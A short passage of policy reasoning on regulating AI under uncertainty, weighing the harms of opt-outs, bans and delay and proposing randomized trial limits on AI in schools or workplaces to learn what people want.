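Lawmakers will often have to act before they have good evidence of what people want, so they should consider how much harm each possible mistake would do. An opt-out that few people use does little damage. A ban on a tool that people value does a lot, and so does waiting if the harm from AI turns out to be large and hard to reverse. A state could begin by limiting AI in some randomly chosen schools or workplaces, then ask the people there whether they wanted to keep the limit. If they did, even though they still used AI everywhere else, lawmakers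 would have good evidence that the limit gave them something they couldn't get by acting alone.
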